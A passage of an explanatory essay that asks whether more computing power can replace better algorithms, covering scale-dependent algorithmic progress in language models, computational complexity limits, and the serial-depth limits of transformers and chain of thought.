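The calculations so far assume that a better method is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by trying to rebuild the 22,000-fold gain from its parts. They trained small transformers with and without well-known improvements, such as newer ways of encoding word order and of adjusting parameters during training. Most were worth less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the switch to transformers, gave a factor of 21.7, but combining the improvements gave only 7.9 because they overlapped. Even after adding estimates from other research for better data and other changes they hadn't tested, the total stayed below 100.

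The missing gains seem to depend on scale. Before 2017, many leading language models were LSTMs, networks that process text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of it. A transformer can instead directly access any earlier token in its context. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes, the transformer's error fell faster as compute grew. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

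A difference in exponents is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose an old method's reducible error is proportional to C^(−0.08), where C is compute, and a new method's to C^(−0.10). The new method then needs compute proportional to only C^0.8 to match the old method at compute C, so its advantage grows as C^0.2. With these made-up exponents, the advantage grows about fourfold with every thousandfold increase in C. If the exponents were equal, the advantage would be constant. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly equal exponents when they compared modern transformers with early ones, which suggests that most later refinements to the design give about the same benefit at any scale.

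They extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023:

| Change | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements whose value doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

Researchers divided compute better between model size and data after Hoffmann's scaling laws, which recommended increasing both about equally, replaced Kaplan's, which favoured larger models. This change mattered only at scales much larger than Kaplan had tested. Together with the switch to transformers, it accounts for 88% of the total gain from algorithms, measured on a logarithmic scale. At the small scale of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of algorithmic progress may have increased efficiency only 20-fold, less than hardware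 improved over the same period.

The estimate extrapolates over several powers of ten from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so a small error in an exponent would produce a large error in the gain. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs well, and better tuning might narrow the difference between them and transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the exponents a quarter larger or smaller, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so that result is more trustworthy than the figure of 352.

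### Dividing the credit

If each algorithmic improvement multiplied effective compute by the same factor at every scale, it would be easy in principle to separate the contributions of computing power and algorithms. Effective compute would equal actual compute times a fixed gain from algorithms, so its logarithm would be the sum of one term for compute and one for algorithms.

When a method's benefit depends on scale, there is no single correct way to divide progress between algorithms and computing power. Suppose a new method multiplies effective compute by 2 on a small computing budget and by 20 on a budget 1,000 times larger. A company that adopts the method and then expands its budget gets a factor of 2 from the method and 10,000 from the expansion. A company that expands first gets 1,000 from the expansion and 20 from the method. Both end up with 20,000 times the effective compute they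 started with, but on a logarithmic scale the method accounts for 7% of the first company's gain and 30% of the second's.

The measured speed of algorithmic progress also depends on which older method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that runs only a few parts of a large network for each token. As computing budgets grow, the advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, even if nobody invents a new algorithm. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about a factor of two, so progress measured against that baseline is zero.

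Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but thinks it has little effect on how AI companies see their own progress. Davidson guesses that they compare new methods with others only a few months old, at close to their current scale, so growth in compute can't inflate the result much. That may be right, but the data needed to check it are private. The estimate of 22,000 covers eleven years and a ten-million-fold growth in compute, which could have inflated it much more.

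### Whether compute deserves credit for the methods

Defenders of the resource view can accept all this and say that the methods that win are simply the ones that use compute well. The transformer fits this description, since its advantage over the LSTM was modest with little compute and grew as compute increased, much as one would expect from Sutton's lesson.

However, the LSTM is also a general learning method with little built-in knowledge of language. Sutton's lesson explains why both methods beat hand-written grammar rules, but not why the transformer did better than the LSTM. Saying afterwards that the transformer "uses compute well" only restates that result. Predicting it would require saying in advance which methods will scale, which is difficult when a method's main advantage doesn't show up in small experiments.

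Without the improvements in the table, a developer would have needed about 3,360 times more compute to match a 2023 model. The compute used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so reaching that level would have taken nearly six more years. Growth in hardware could eventually have closed this gap, unlike the gap between some classical algorithms and brute force.

Another reply is that finding better methods also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, progress would be about 3.5 times faster with ten times more research labour and the same compute, about 2.8 times faster with ten times more compute and the same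 labour, and ten times faster with ten times more of both.

Tadepalli applies this to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that research at Anthropic had sped up over the past year and attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Allowing for that, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. The exponents are assumptions, although Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this formula. Outsiders can't check much of METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

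This reply is stronger than the claim that winning methods use compute well, because estimates based on final training runs leave out the compute a company used earlier on experiments, and they count some of its effect as algorithmic progress. But experiments need ideas to test, and testing an important idea can take little compute. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 trained their largest model in three and a half days on eight graphics cards. Discovering how valuable the idea was took vastly more compute.

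## Problems that more computing power does not solve

About six more years of growth in computing budgets could have made up for the lack of the transformer and other improvements in language models. For some problems, though, no amount of hardware can make up for a bad algorithm. Critics of the resource view argue that such problems are common, so a mind with a million times our computing power might solve problems only slightly larger than those we already solve.

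### Naam's argument

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist Ramez Naam argues against the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which each AI designs a more intelligent one and AI far surpasses any human almost at once. His objection is that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows faster than their size. Computational chemistry began in the 1950s, and a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did then. Yet chemists still can't calculate exactly how a molecule behaves if it has more than a few electrons. They use approximations, and even the fastest and least accurate of these take time proportional to *N*² for a system of size *N*.

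Naam then supposes that designing a mind is also an *N*² problem, so that doubling the effort multiplies the resulting intelligence by only √2. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one about 41% more intelligent than itself. The new AI is only 1.41 times as intelligent as its designer, so its successor gains √1.41, or 19%, and the one after that gains 9%. The gains multiply to 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), which is 2, so progress levels off at twice the intelligence of the first AI.

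This ceiling comes from the assumption that only an AI's advantage over its designer counts. An alternative is to assume that design work accumulates, that reaching intelligence *I* takes a total of *I*² units of effort, and that a mind of intelligence *I* supplies *I* units a year. Going from 10 to 11 then takes 21 units, or about two years, and going from 100 to 101 takes 201 units, which is also about two years. Intelligence therefore rises at a steady rate without limit. A post by Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, assumes that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its logarithm, which makes growth only slightly faster than steady. Neither of these models has a takeoff or a ceiling. Like the model with the ceiling, they depend on a guess about how hard it is to design a mind, which nobody has measured.

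In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern reconstructs the general argument behind Naam's, roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to do belong to hard complexity classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve problems in these classes only when the problems are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
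5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So even if AIs become the best agents, they will make little difference.

Gwern thinks that the conclusion follows from the premises but that each of the first five premises is false or doubtful. The first three matter most here because they concern what a reasoner can solve, while the fourth and fifth concern what the solutions are worth.

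### What a million times more steps can do

The third premise is true of an agent that uses an exponential method and already has a lot of computing power. The table compares budgets of 10²⁰ and 10²⁶ steps. The larger budget is generous for a single problem, since the entire training run of a leading AI model takes roughly 10²⁶ operations.

| Steps for size *n* | Largest *n* with 10²⁰ steps | Largest *n* with 10²⁶ steps | Gain |
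|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 10²⁰ | 10²⁶ | A million times larger |
| *n*² | 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ | A thousand times larger |
| 1.3ⁿ | 175 | 228 | 53 more |
| 2^(*n*/2) | 132 | 172 | 40 more |
| 2ⁿ | 66 | 86 | 20 more |

Even with a million times more steps, the 2ⁿ method can only solve problems half as large as those the 1.3ⁿ method can solve with the original step budget. To solve problems of size 175, the 2ⁿ method would need about 5 × 10³² times the original budget.

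The improvement from 2ⁿ to 2^(n/2) is real. Suppose an accountant wants to know which of 60 invoices add up to a payment of exactly £10,000. Trying every selection takes about 10¹⁸ attempts. A better method splits the invoices into two groups of 30 and lists the total of every selection from each group, about a billion totals per group. It then sorts one list and, for each total in the other, looks up the amount needed to make £10,000. This takes tens of billions of steps, though it also needs memory to store the totals.

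Growth rates describe very large problems, so they can mislead about problems of ordinary size. One example is 3-SAT, which asks whether there is a way to set *n* switches that meets every condition on a list. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Complexity theorists widely believed the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that the worst cases of 3-SAT take time that grows exponentially with *n*. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly 2 to the power of a constant times *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*).

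That grows more slowly than any exponential, but the difference matters only when the number of switches is enormous. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a million switches is still 97% of *n*. The algorithm would become faster than a 1.3ⁿ method only at about 2⁶⁰⁰ switches, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist who had long doubted the hypothesis, calls the refutation "still a theoretical result" in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. The refutation also doesn't extend to every NP-hard problem. The best algorithms for the travelling-salesman problem still take about 2ⁿ steps.

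### Problems that no algorithm can make easy

Some problems stay hard whatever algorithm is used, although the table might suggest otherwise. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved this in 1965 with the time hierarchy theorem, which states, roughly, that a computer with more time can always solve some problems that no algorithm can solve in less time. More exactly, if a time limit *g*(*n*) grows faster than *f*(*n*) × log *f*(*n*), then some yes-or-no problem has an algorithm that finishes within *g*(*n*) steps but none that finishes within *f*(*n*).

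The proof constructs such a problem. The input is the text of a program, and the answer depends on what the program does when it reads its own text and runs for up to the time limit *g*(*n*), where *n* is the length of the text. The correct answer is "yes" if the program answers "no" in time, and "no" otherwise. A computer can solve this problem by running the program until the limit and reversing its answer. The logarithm in the theorem allows for the extra steps needed for one program to run another.

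Now suppose some program F solved the same problem within *f*(*n*) steps. If F reads its own text, it finishes before the limit, so the correct answer is by definition the opposite of whatever F says. F is therefore wrong about itself, and no such program can exist. (If F's text is too short for the limit to apply, its author can lengthen it with comments that the computer ignores.)

Some problems can be solved in exponential time but never in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP. Chess on an *n* × *n* board is an example. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position takes exponential time as the board grows.

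The theorem partly supports the resource view, since it means that cleverness can't always replace computing time. But where the necessary time is exponential, no realistic amount of computing power is enough. Even a superhuman reasoner couldn't play perfectly on a very large board.

Proving that a familiar, useful problem requires a minimum number of steps is harder, but AI systems produced several such proofs in November 2026. Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers, which neural networks do constantly, takes *n*³ multiplications by the school method. OpenAI had found a method whose number of steps grows as *n*^2.25, and Fortnow and Gasarch describe OpenAI's proof that any method needs at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI also reduced the steps needed for the Fourier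 transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, from *n* log *n* to about *n*√(log *n*), and proved that this is the minimum for a standard class of methods.

OpenAI and Anthropic both proved another result, VP ≠ VNP, about two similar-looking formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For an *n* × *n* table, they combine the same *n*! products of entries, but the permanent adds them all, while the determinant subtracts half. The subtractions make it possible to compute the determinant in about *n*³ steps. Fortnow explains that any method that uses only addition and multiplication needs more steps than any polynomial in *n* to compute the permanent.

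These minimums apply to programs that work entirely by arithmetic, and programs that manipulate individual bits might do better. P versus NP was still unsolved in early December 2026.

### Typical cases

Gwern's main objection to the first premise is that proofs of hardness usually apply to algorithms that must give an exact answer in every case, including the worst. A reasoner often does not need an exact answer, or an answer in every case.

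Most cases of a hard problem may be much easier than the worst case. Software has found the shortest tour of as many as 85,900 cities, although a method that takes 2ⁿ steps could not finish for even a hundred. SAT solvers, which are programs for problems like 3-SAT, routinely handle planning and software-checking tasks. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a solver that handled a planning problem with 1.46 million switches and 142 million conditions. A modern solver sets one switch, works out which other switches that forces, and continues until it reaches a contradiction. It then finds the choices that caused the contradiction and adds a condition that forbids that combination. Each failure rules out a huge number of other settings that would have failed for the same reason. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis will ever beat this method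 in practice.

Some problems seem to be hard in nearly every case, and cryptographers look for them because a code would be useless if only a few of its keys were hard to break. RSA encryption relies on one such problem, factoring the product of two large random primes. A program can multiply the primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but no published method can recover them from a product of the usual size on existing computers.

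Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so this is evidence only about the methods people know. In November 2026 Google published a new factoring algorithm. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) describes it as important in theory but no use for breaking codes in practice.

### Approximate answers

A route slightly longer than the shortest one is good enough for a delivery company. Software has found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. The chemists Naam describes also rely on approximations, though he warns that an approximate answer might be wrong in a way that matters.

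For some problems, however, finding even a good approximation is NP-hard. The clearest evidence is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October 2026. The conjecture concerns problems like setting all the clocks in a building, each with *p* hours on its face, from a list of reports such as "the kitchen clock is three hours ahead of the clock in the hall". If all the reports are correct, setting one clock is enough to work out the rest. If 1% of the reports are wrong and nobody knows which, this method fails because each error spreads to the clocks set from it.

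The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, writing on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, states the Unique Games Conjecture in terms of equations of the form *x* − *y* = *b*, where the numbers wrap around after *p* values, like hours on a clock. The conjecture says that if *p* is large enough, it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy just 1% of the equations, even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of them.

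*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture implies that many approximation methods are already as good as they can get. An example is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. A random division separates half the pairs on average. A method from the 1990s represents each person as a point on a sphere in many dimensions, pushes rivals apart, and cuts the sphere in two with a random plane. On average, it separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division would. Guaranteeing 88% is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP.

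This limit is about worst cases, and the same method often does much better on real networks. Some problems, though, are much harder to approximate. One is finding the point nearest to a given target in a lattice, a regular grid of points in *n*-dimensional space. Aaronson reports in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an internal OpenAI model proved it is NP-hard even to find a grid point at most *n*^*c* times as far away as the nearest one, for some fixed *c* above zero. An approximation with an error that large would be useless for most purposes.

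### Random choices

Algorithms that make random choices can be much faster than the best known algorithms that don't. Suppose a programmer wants to check whether two long formulas always give the same result, and one of them is a product of 100 brackets with two terms each. Multiplying it out could produce 2¹⁰⁰ terms. Putting random numbers into both formulas and comparing the results is much easier. If neither formula has a degree above 100 and the programmer draws each number from a range of 10,000, two different formulas will agree at most 1% of the time. After five tests, the risk of a mistake is at most one in 10 billion.

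Most complexity theorists expect that random choices never save more than a polynomial factor of time. If so, randomness can't make an exponentially hard problem feasible. Aaronson lists this conjecture, P = BPP, as missing from OpenAI's October results, but one of those results, L = BPL, settles the question for computers with very little memory.

L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The computer can reread the input any number of times but can't write on it. For an input of a billion characters, each position takes about 30 bits to record, so the computer can keep track of only a few positions at once. BPL is the class of problems that such a computer can solve in polynomial time if it is also allowed to flip coins and to give a wrong answer at most a third of the time.

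A person lost in a maze who can remember only their current position will almost certainly find the exit eventually by choosing every turn at random. In 2005 Omer Reingold found a way to do this without random choices, using only slightly more memory. The proof that L = BPL extends this result to every problem that a low-memory computer can solve with random choices, although solving it without them may take much longer.

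### Special structure and changed problems

Many problems have regularities that make them easier than the general case. Sorting a million items by comparing pairs takes about 20 million comparisons. But if the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can go through them once and count how many papers got each mark. The minimum for sorting by comparison doesn't apply here, because the program never compares two marks.

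The advantage disappears without the regularity, and somebody has to notice the regularity first. In cryptography, for example, some new codes meant to resist quantum computers rely on lattice problems. Designers gave many of these lattices extra structure to make the keys smaller and faster to use. Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, describes an Anthropic algorithm that exploits such structure to solve some of these problems on a quantum computer, in theory much faster than earlier methods. At the key sizes in real use, it is far slower than existing attacks. Anthropic found no such algorithm for lattices without the structure, and no better attack on either kind with ordinary computers.

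A reasoner can also change the problem. Gwern mentions warehouse robots that get by with poor vision because their owners put barcodes on the floor. Likewise, spy agencies that can't factor a key often steal it. This works only if solving a different problem serves the same purpose. A mathematician who wants to know whether a particular conjecture is true can't substitute an easier one.

Both of these last two workarounds apply to protein folding, one of the problems that Naam mentions. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard even in simplified models in which the chain lies on a grid. But in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in an international contest about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It learned from about 170,000 known shapes and from the sequences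 of related proteins, rather than simulating the folding. The related sequences help because positions in the chain that tend to change together as a protein evolves probably touch in the folded shape.

AlphaFold could succeed because natural proteins are not worst cases of the folding problem. Most fold reliably within seconds or less, and evolution tends to eliminate those that don't. AlphaFold's predictions are less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, and they show the final shape but not how the chain reaches it.

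AlphaFold counts against a strong version of the resource view. Decades of faster hardware had not solved the problem of predicting protein structures, while DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics cards, a modest amount by the standards of the time. But the method depended on decades of laboratory data, and it would have been impractical to run on 1970s computers.

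### How fast algorithms improve

A few examples can't show how often better algorithms matter more than hardware. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) takes a broader view, drawing on 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. It identifies 113 problems that textbook authors considered important and records each time somebody found an exact algorithm with a better worst-case growth rate.

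The maximum subarray problem is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest total. For a list of *n* numbers, the obvious method adds up every possible stretch from scratch, which takes about *n*³ steps. Ulf Grenander's method keeps a running total as it extends each stretch, which takes about *n*² steps. For a list of a million numbers, that is about a millionth as many steps.

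Sherry and Thompson compared these gains with the growth in chip performance between 1978 and 2017:

| Size of problem | Improvement per year for the median problem | Share of problems on which algorithms improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

For most problems, hardware improved faster than algorithms at all three sizes. Nearly half of the problems saw little or no algorithmic progress. But for 14% of them, algorithms improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because a polynomial-time method replaced an exponential-time one. No growth in hardware could have matched that. Both sides of the dispute can find support in this study, but the extreme cases matter more for the claim that resources are enough, because even one problem that a good algorithm can solve and brute force never can is a counterexample.

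Growth rates can exaggerate progress because they leave out fixed overhead. Fortnow and Gasarch describe an Anthropic algorithm for finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. It takes about *n*^1.9992 steps, where the old method took *n*². Even for a list of a billion numbers, the new method saves less than 2% of the steps, and only if it has no extra overhead. Sherry and Thompson checked for such overhead in the 65% of problems for which they could reconstruct the number of steps, and found that it made little difference overall.

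*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and usually came in small steps. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared 20-year-old SAT solvers on new computers with new solvers on 20-year-old computers, and found that progress in algorithms had mattered at least as much as progress in hardware.

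Factoring records seem at first to come from more computing power. In 2020 a team used open-source software to factor an 829-bit RSA challenge number, a computation that would have taken one processor core about 2,700 years. This was the public record until September 2026. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of Cognition, an AI company, then reached 862 bits, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits, or 270 digits. Their AI coding agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and ran it on idle machines, without needing a new factoring method.

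The best practical method for factoring numbers this large is the number field sieve. By the usual formula for its running time, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. According to PostQuantum.com's article, Weis thinks many organisations with large fleets of graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. But breaking a 2,048-bit key, a common size today, would take tens of billions of times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number.

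The record also depended on an old algorithmic advance. Trying every possible divisor of an 896-bit number could take about 10¹³⁵ divisions, so no collection of idle machines could have made visible progress that way. More computing power extended the record only because mathematicians had already found a method whose running time grows much more slowly as the numbers get longer.

### What hardness means for intelligence

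Computationally hard problems are hard for both humans and machines. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson says that P ≠ NP, even if true, would not imply any difference between the two. A machine could outdo us without solving every NP problem quickly, as long as its imperfect rules of thumb were better than ours. A limit on every reasoner would matter to the comparison only if humans were already close to it.

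In chess, people turned out to be far from the limit. A position has about 35 legal moves on average, so a program that examines every continuation needs roughly 1,000 times more computing power to look one move further ahead for each side. Gwern's third premise describes this kind of small gain, yet such gains were enough for programs to far surpass the best humans. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 with a 2016 program's rating of 3358. By the standard rating formula, the program would score about 94% against Carlsen, and Gwern calculates that it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. The fourth premise is therefore false for chess and probably for many other competitions, because the reward goes to whoever plays better, even if both are far from perfect.

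Better search methods also helped the programs. Alpha-beta pruning skips continuations that can't affect the choice of move, and at best it doubles the depth a program can search in the same time. To double the depth through hardware alone, a program that examined a billion positions would have to examine a billion billion in the same time.

Theorem proving is another of Gwern's examples of a hard task, and no algorithm can decide every mathematical statement. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that people who work on such computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work". But AI has now proved theorems that experts had worked on for many years, including the Unique Games Conjecture. Either these theorems were easier than the worst cases or the AI had better methods for finding proofs. In either case, human experts were not near the limit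 of what was possible, despite the general difficulty of mathematics.

The complexity objection therefore doesn't rule out superhuman reasoners that are much better than people. It does refute the claim that enough hardware can replace any algorithm. That conclusion doesn't rest on P ≠ NP or any other unproven conjecture, because brute-force factoring would take up to 10¹³⁵ divisions and known methods take far fewer.

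A defender of the resource view can give up that claim and still hold that finding good algorithms is itself a matter of computing power, whether people direct the search or it happens through training. The table of growth rates doesn't directly count against this, since it compares methods that are already known.

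## Serial steps and memory: why resources are not interchangeable

The step counts in the table of growth rates don't show whether a computer takes the steps one after another or many at once, and neither do FLOP counts. But a machine that does a million operations at once can't always replace one that does a million in a row. "More memory" is just as vague, since it can mean room for more data, faster access to the data, or the ability to keep what one learns. The resource view therefore needs a longer list than compute, memory and compression.

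### Parallel and serial work

Suppose an office has to add up 1,024 numbers. One clerk working alone has to do 1,023 additions, one after another. With 512 clerks, each can add one pair, then half of them can add the results in pairs, and so on. The total is ready after ten rounds because many of the additions can be done at the same time, or in parallel.

Predicting Rule 110, the row of on-or-off cells, is different. Working out the state of a 1,000-cell row after 1,000 steps takes a million updates. A thousand processors, each updating one cell, can finish in 1,000 rounds. Adding another thousand would barely help, because nobody can work out the row at step 501 before the row at step 500, but processors that ran twice as fast would halve the time.

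Extra hardware can speed this up a little, but the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of steps skipped. A cell's state ten steps from now depends only on the current states of that cell and the ten on each side, so a table of all 2²¹ patterns of those 21 cells, about two million, lets a computer jump ten steps at once. Jumping 20 steps takes a table of two trillion patterns, and jumping 100 takes about 3 × 10⁶⁰.

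Some rules have a shortcut. Under Rule 15, which language models learned easily in the experiments by Finzi and colleagues, each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbour at every step. After 48 steps, each cell therefore has the starting state of the cell 48 places to its left. Rule 110 probably has no such shortcut. It is P-complete, so a fast parallel method for it would yield one for every problem in P, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

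*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress on many important problems, including physical simulation, planning and mathematical reasoning, requires more sequential steps, not just more computation. It compares easy Sudoku puzzles, where a solver can fill in many squares independently, with hard ones, where each square depends on others. A set of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but adding solvers speeds up only the easy set.

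Some of the experiments they cite support this. In one simulated robot-control task, a network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, although the wider network had roughly a hundred times as many connections. On four sets of mathematics problems, language models did better with one long chain of thought than with a majority vote among several shorter ones that used the same number of tokens in total. But voting is a fairly weak use of parallel computation. A thousand attempts help much more when a program can check each answer, since only one has to be right. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues also accept that a problem can be serial in its worst cases while parallel methods solve most everyday cases or give good enough approximations.

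### What a transformer can do in one pass

A transformer sends a text through a stack of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once. This makes transformers fast to train on parallel hardware. The number of layers stays the same however long the problem is.

In complexity theory, the problems that such shallow machines can solve form a class called TC⁰. It contains the yes-or-no problems that a circuit can solve with the same number of layers however long the input is. A circuit here is a network of simple gates, some of which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input's length. Such circuits can add, multiply and sort numbers.

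In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer can't solve any problem outside TC⁰ in a single pass if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. That is enough precision to record a position in the text. In *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*, Chiang (2024) extended the limit to precision far beyond what is practical. Making the transformer wider doesn't remove this limit. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) report that transformers whose width grows as a fixed power of the input's length can solve every problem in TC⁰, but none outside it.

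Many problems that an ordinary computer solves quickly seem to be outside TC⁰. One example is deciding whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules such as "if the pump is on and the valve is open, the tank fills". A program can apply the rules repeatedly until it finds nothing new. But if each rule depends on the result of the one before, a chain of 10,000 rules takes 10,000 rounds, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

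However, nobody has proved that this problem has no shortcut. The argument assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than P, which nearly all complexity theorists believe but which Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as an open question in August 2026. It is very hard to prove that a problem needs large circuits. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that an OpenAI paper from November 2026 includes a proof that any circuit needs slightly more than a linear number of gates to check a list for duplicates, whereas earlier bounds for comparable problems were only linear. That result does not separate TC⁰ from P, because a shallow circuit can find duplicates by comparing every pair of items at once.

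The limit also applies only to inputs that grow indefinitely, so a real model might never reach it on problems of ordinary size. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates that, for each token, Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters can do at most 4,490 operations in a row, and the one with 27 billion at most 11,662. Each step is small, so just adding up 1,024 numbers takes ten of them, as it did in the office. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters but gets only about 2.6 times as many steps in a row. Doubling the length of the text adds 8 steps for the small model and 20 for the large one.

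### What a chain of thought adds

A model that writes down an intermediate result and reads it back can pass through its layers again, starting from that result. The number of serial steps it can take then grows with the length of the text it writes.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that the benefit of writing intermediate tokens depends on how their number grows with the input's length. Logarithmic growth helps little. If the number grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can keep track of a changing situation, such as which of five cups hides a ball after a long list of swaps. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

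The proof has a transformer imitate a Turing machine, which moves back and forth along a tape and changes one symbol at a time. Each token that the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol written and the direction of the move. To find out what is now on the tape at the machine's position, the transformer does three things:

1. It adds up all the past moves to find the current position.
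2. It finds the last time the machine was there.
3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote at that time.

The notes therefore provide memory as well as more steps. The proof uses an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier tokens. It also shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them. The notes can also be impractically long. A method that takes *n*² steps would need 100 million tokens for an input of length 10,000, while Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of the most a real model can process at once.

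In principle, longer notes never stop being useful. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that transformers can solve strictly more problems with about *n*^1.01 written steps than with about *n*, and similarly for any larger budget. Unlike the argument about single passes, this proof doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. It starts from the time hierarchy theorem, which shows only that a much bigger increase helps, such as from *n* steps to *n*⁹. Le and colleagues narrowed the gap by padding problems with meaningless symbols. Padding makes the input longer without making the problem harder, so the same number of steps becomes a smaller budget relative to the input. If a slight increase in the budget didn't help, padding would show that the next slight increase didn't help either, and so on up to *n*⁹, which contradicts the time hierarchy theorem.

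Experiments fit this theory quite well. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that writing out steps improved results only on P-complete tasks, not on tasks in TC⁰, which a model can in principle do in one pass.

The extra steps don't have to be in words. A looped transformer feeds its internal numbers back through the same layers without writing anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such a model can do any deterministic computation a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. But repetition alone is not enough. Diffusion models make images by cleaning up random noise over many rounds, yet Liu, Preechakul and colleagues proved that if each round stays within TC⁰ and the output has a fixed size, the whole process also stays within TC⁰, even with infinitely many rounds. This may be why image quality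 stops improving after about 300 rounds.

### Trading memory for time

The table for jumping ahead in Rule 110 uses memory to save time. A computer can also save memory by deleting results and recomputing them when it needs them, which takes more time.

Engineers often save memory by doing extra computation when they train neural networks. Training normally uses the output of every layer, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. With 100 layers, a program can instead save every tenth output and recompute the others ten at a time. It then holds about 20 outputs at once instead of 100, but does about a third more computation.

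That trade is a good one, but it depends on the regular structure of the network. Ryan Williams found one that works for any computation. A Turing machine that runs for *t* steps may use up to about *t* cells of memory, and since the 1970s the best general method for simulating it with less had needed about *t*/log *t*. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) reduced this to about √(*t* log *t*). Ignoring constant factors, a computation of a million steps would need about 4,500 cells instead of 50,000.

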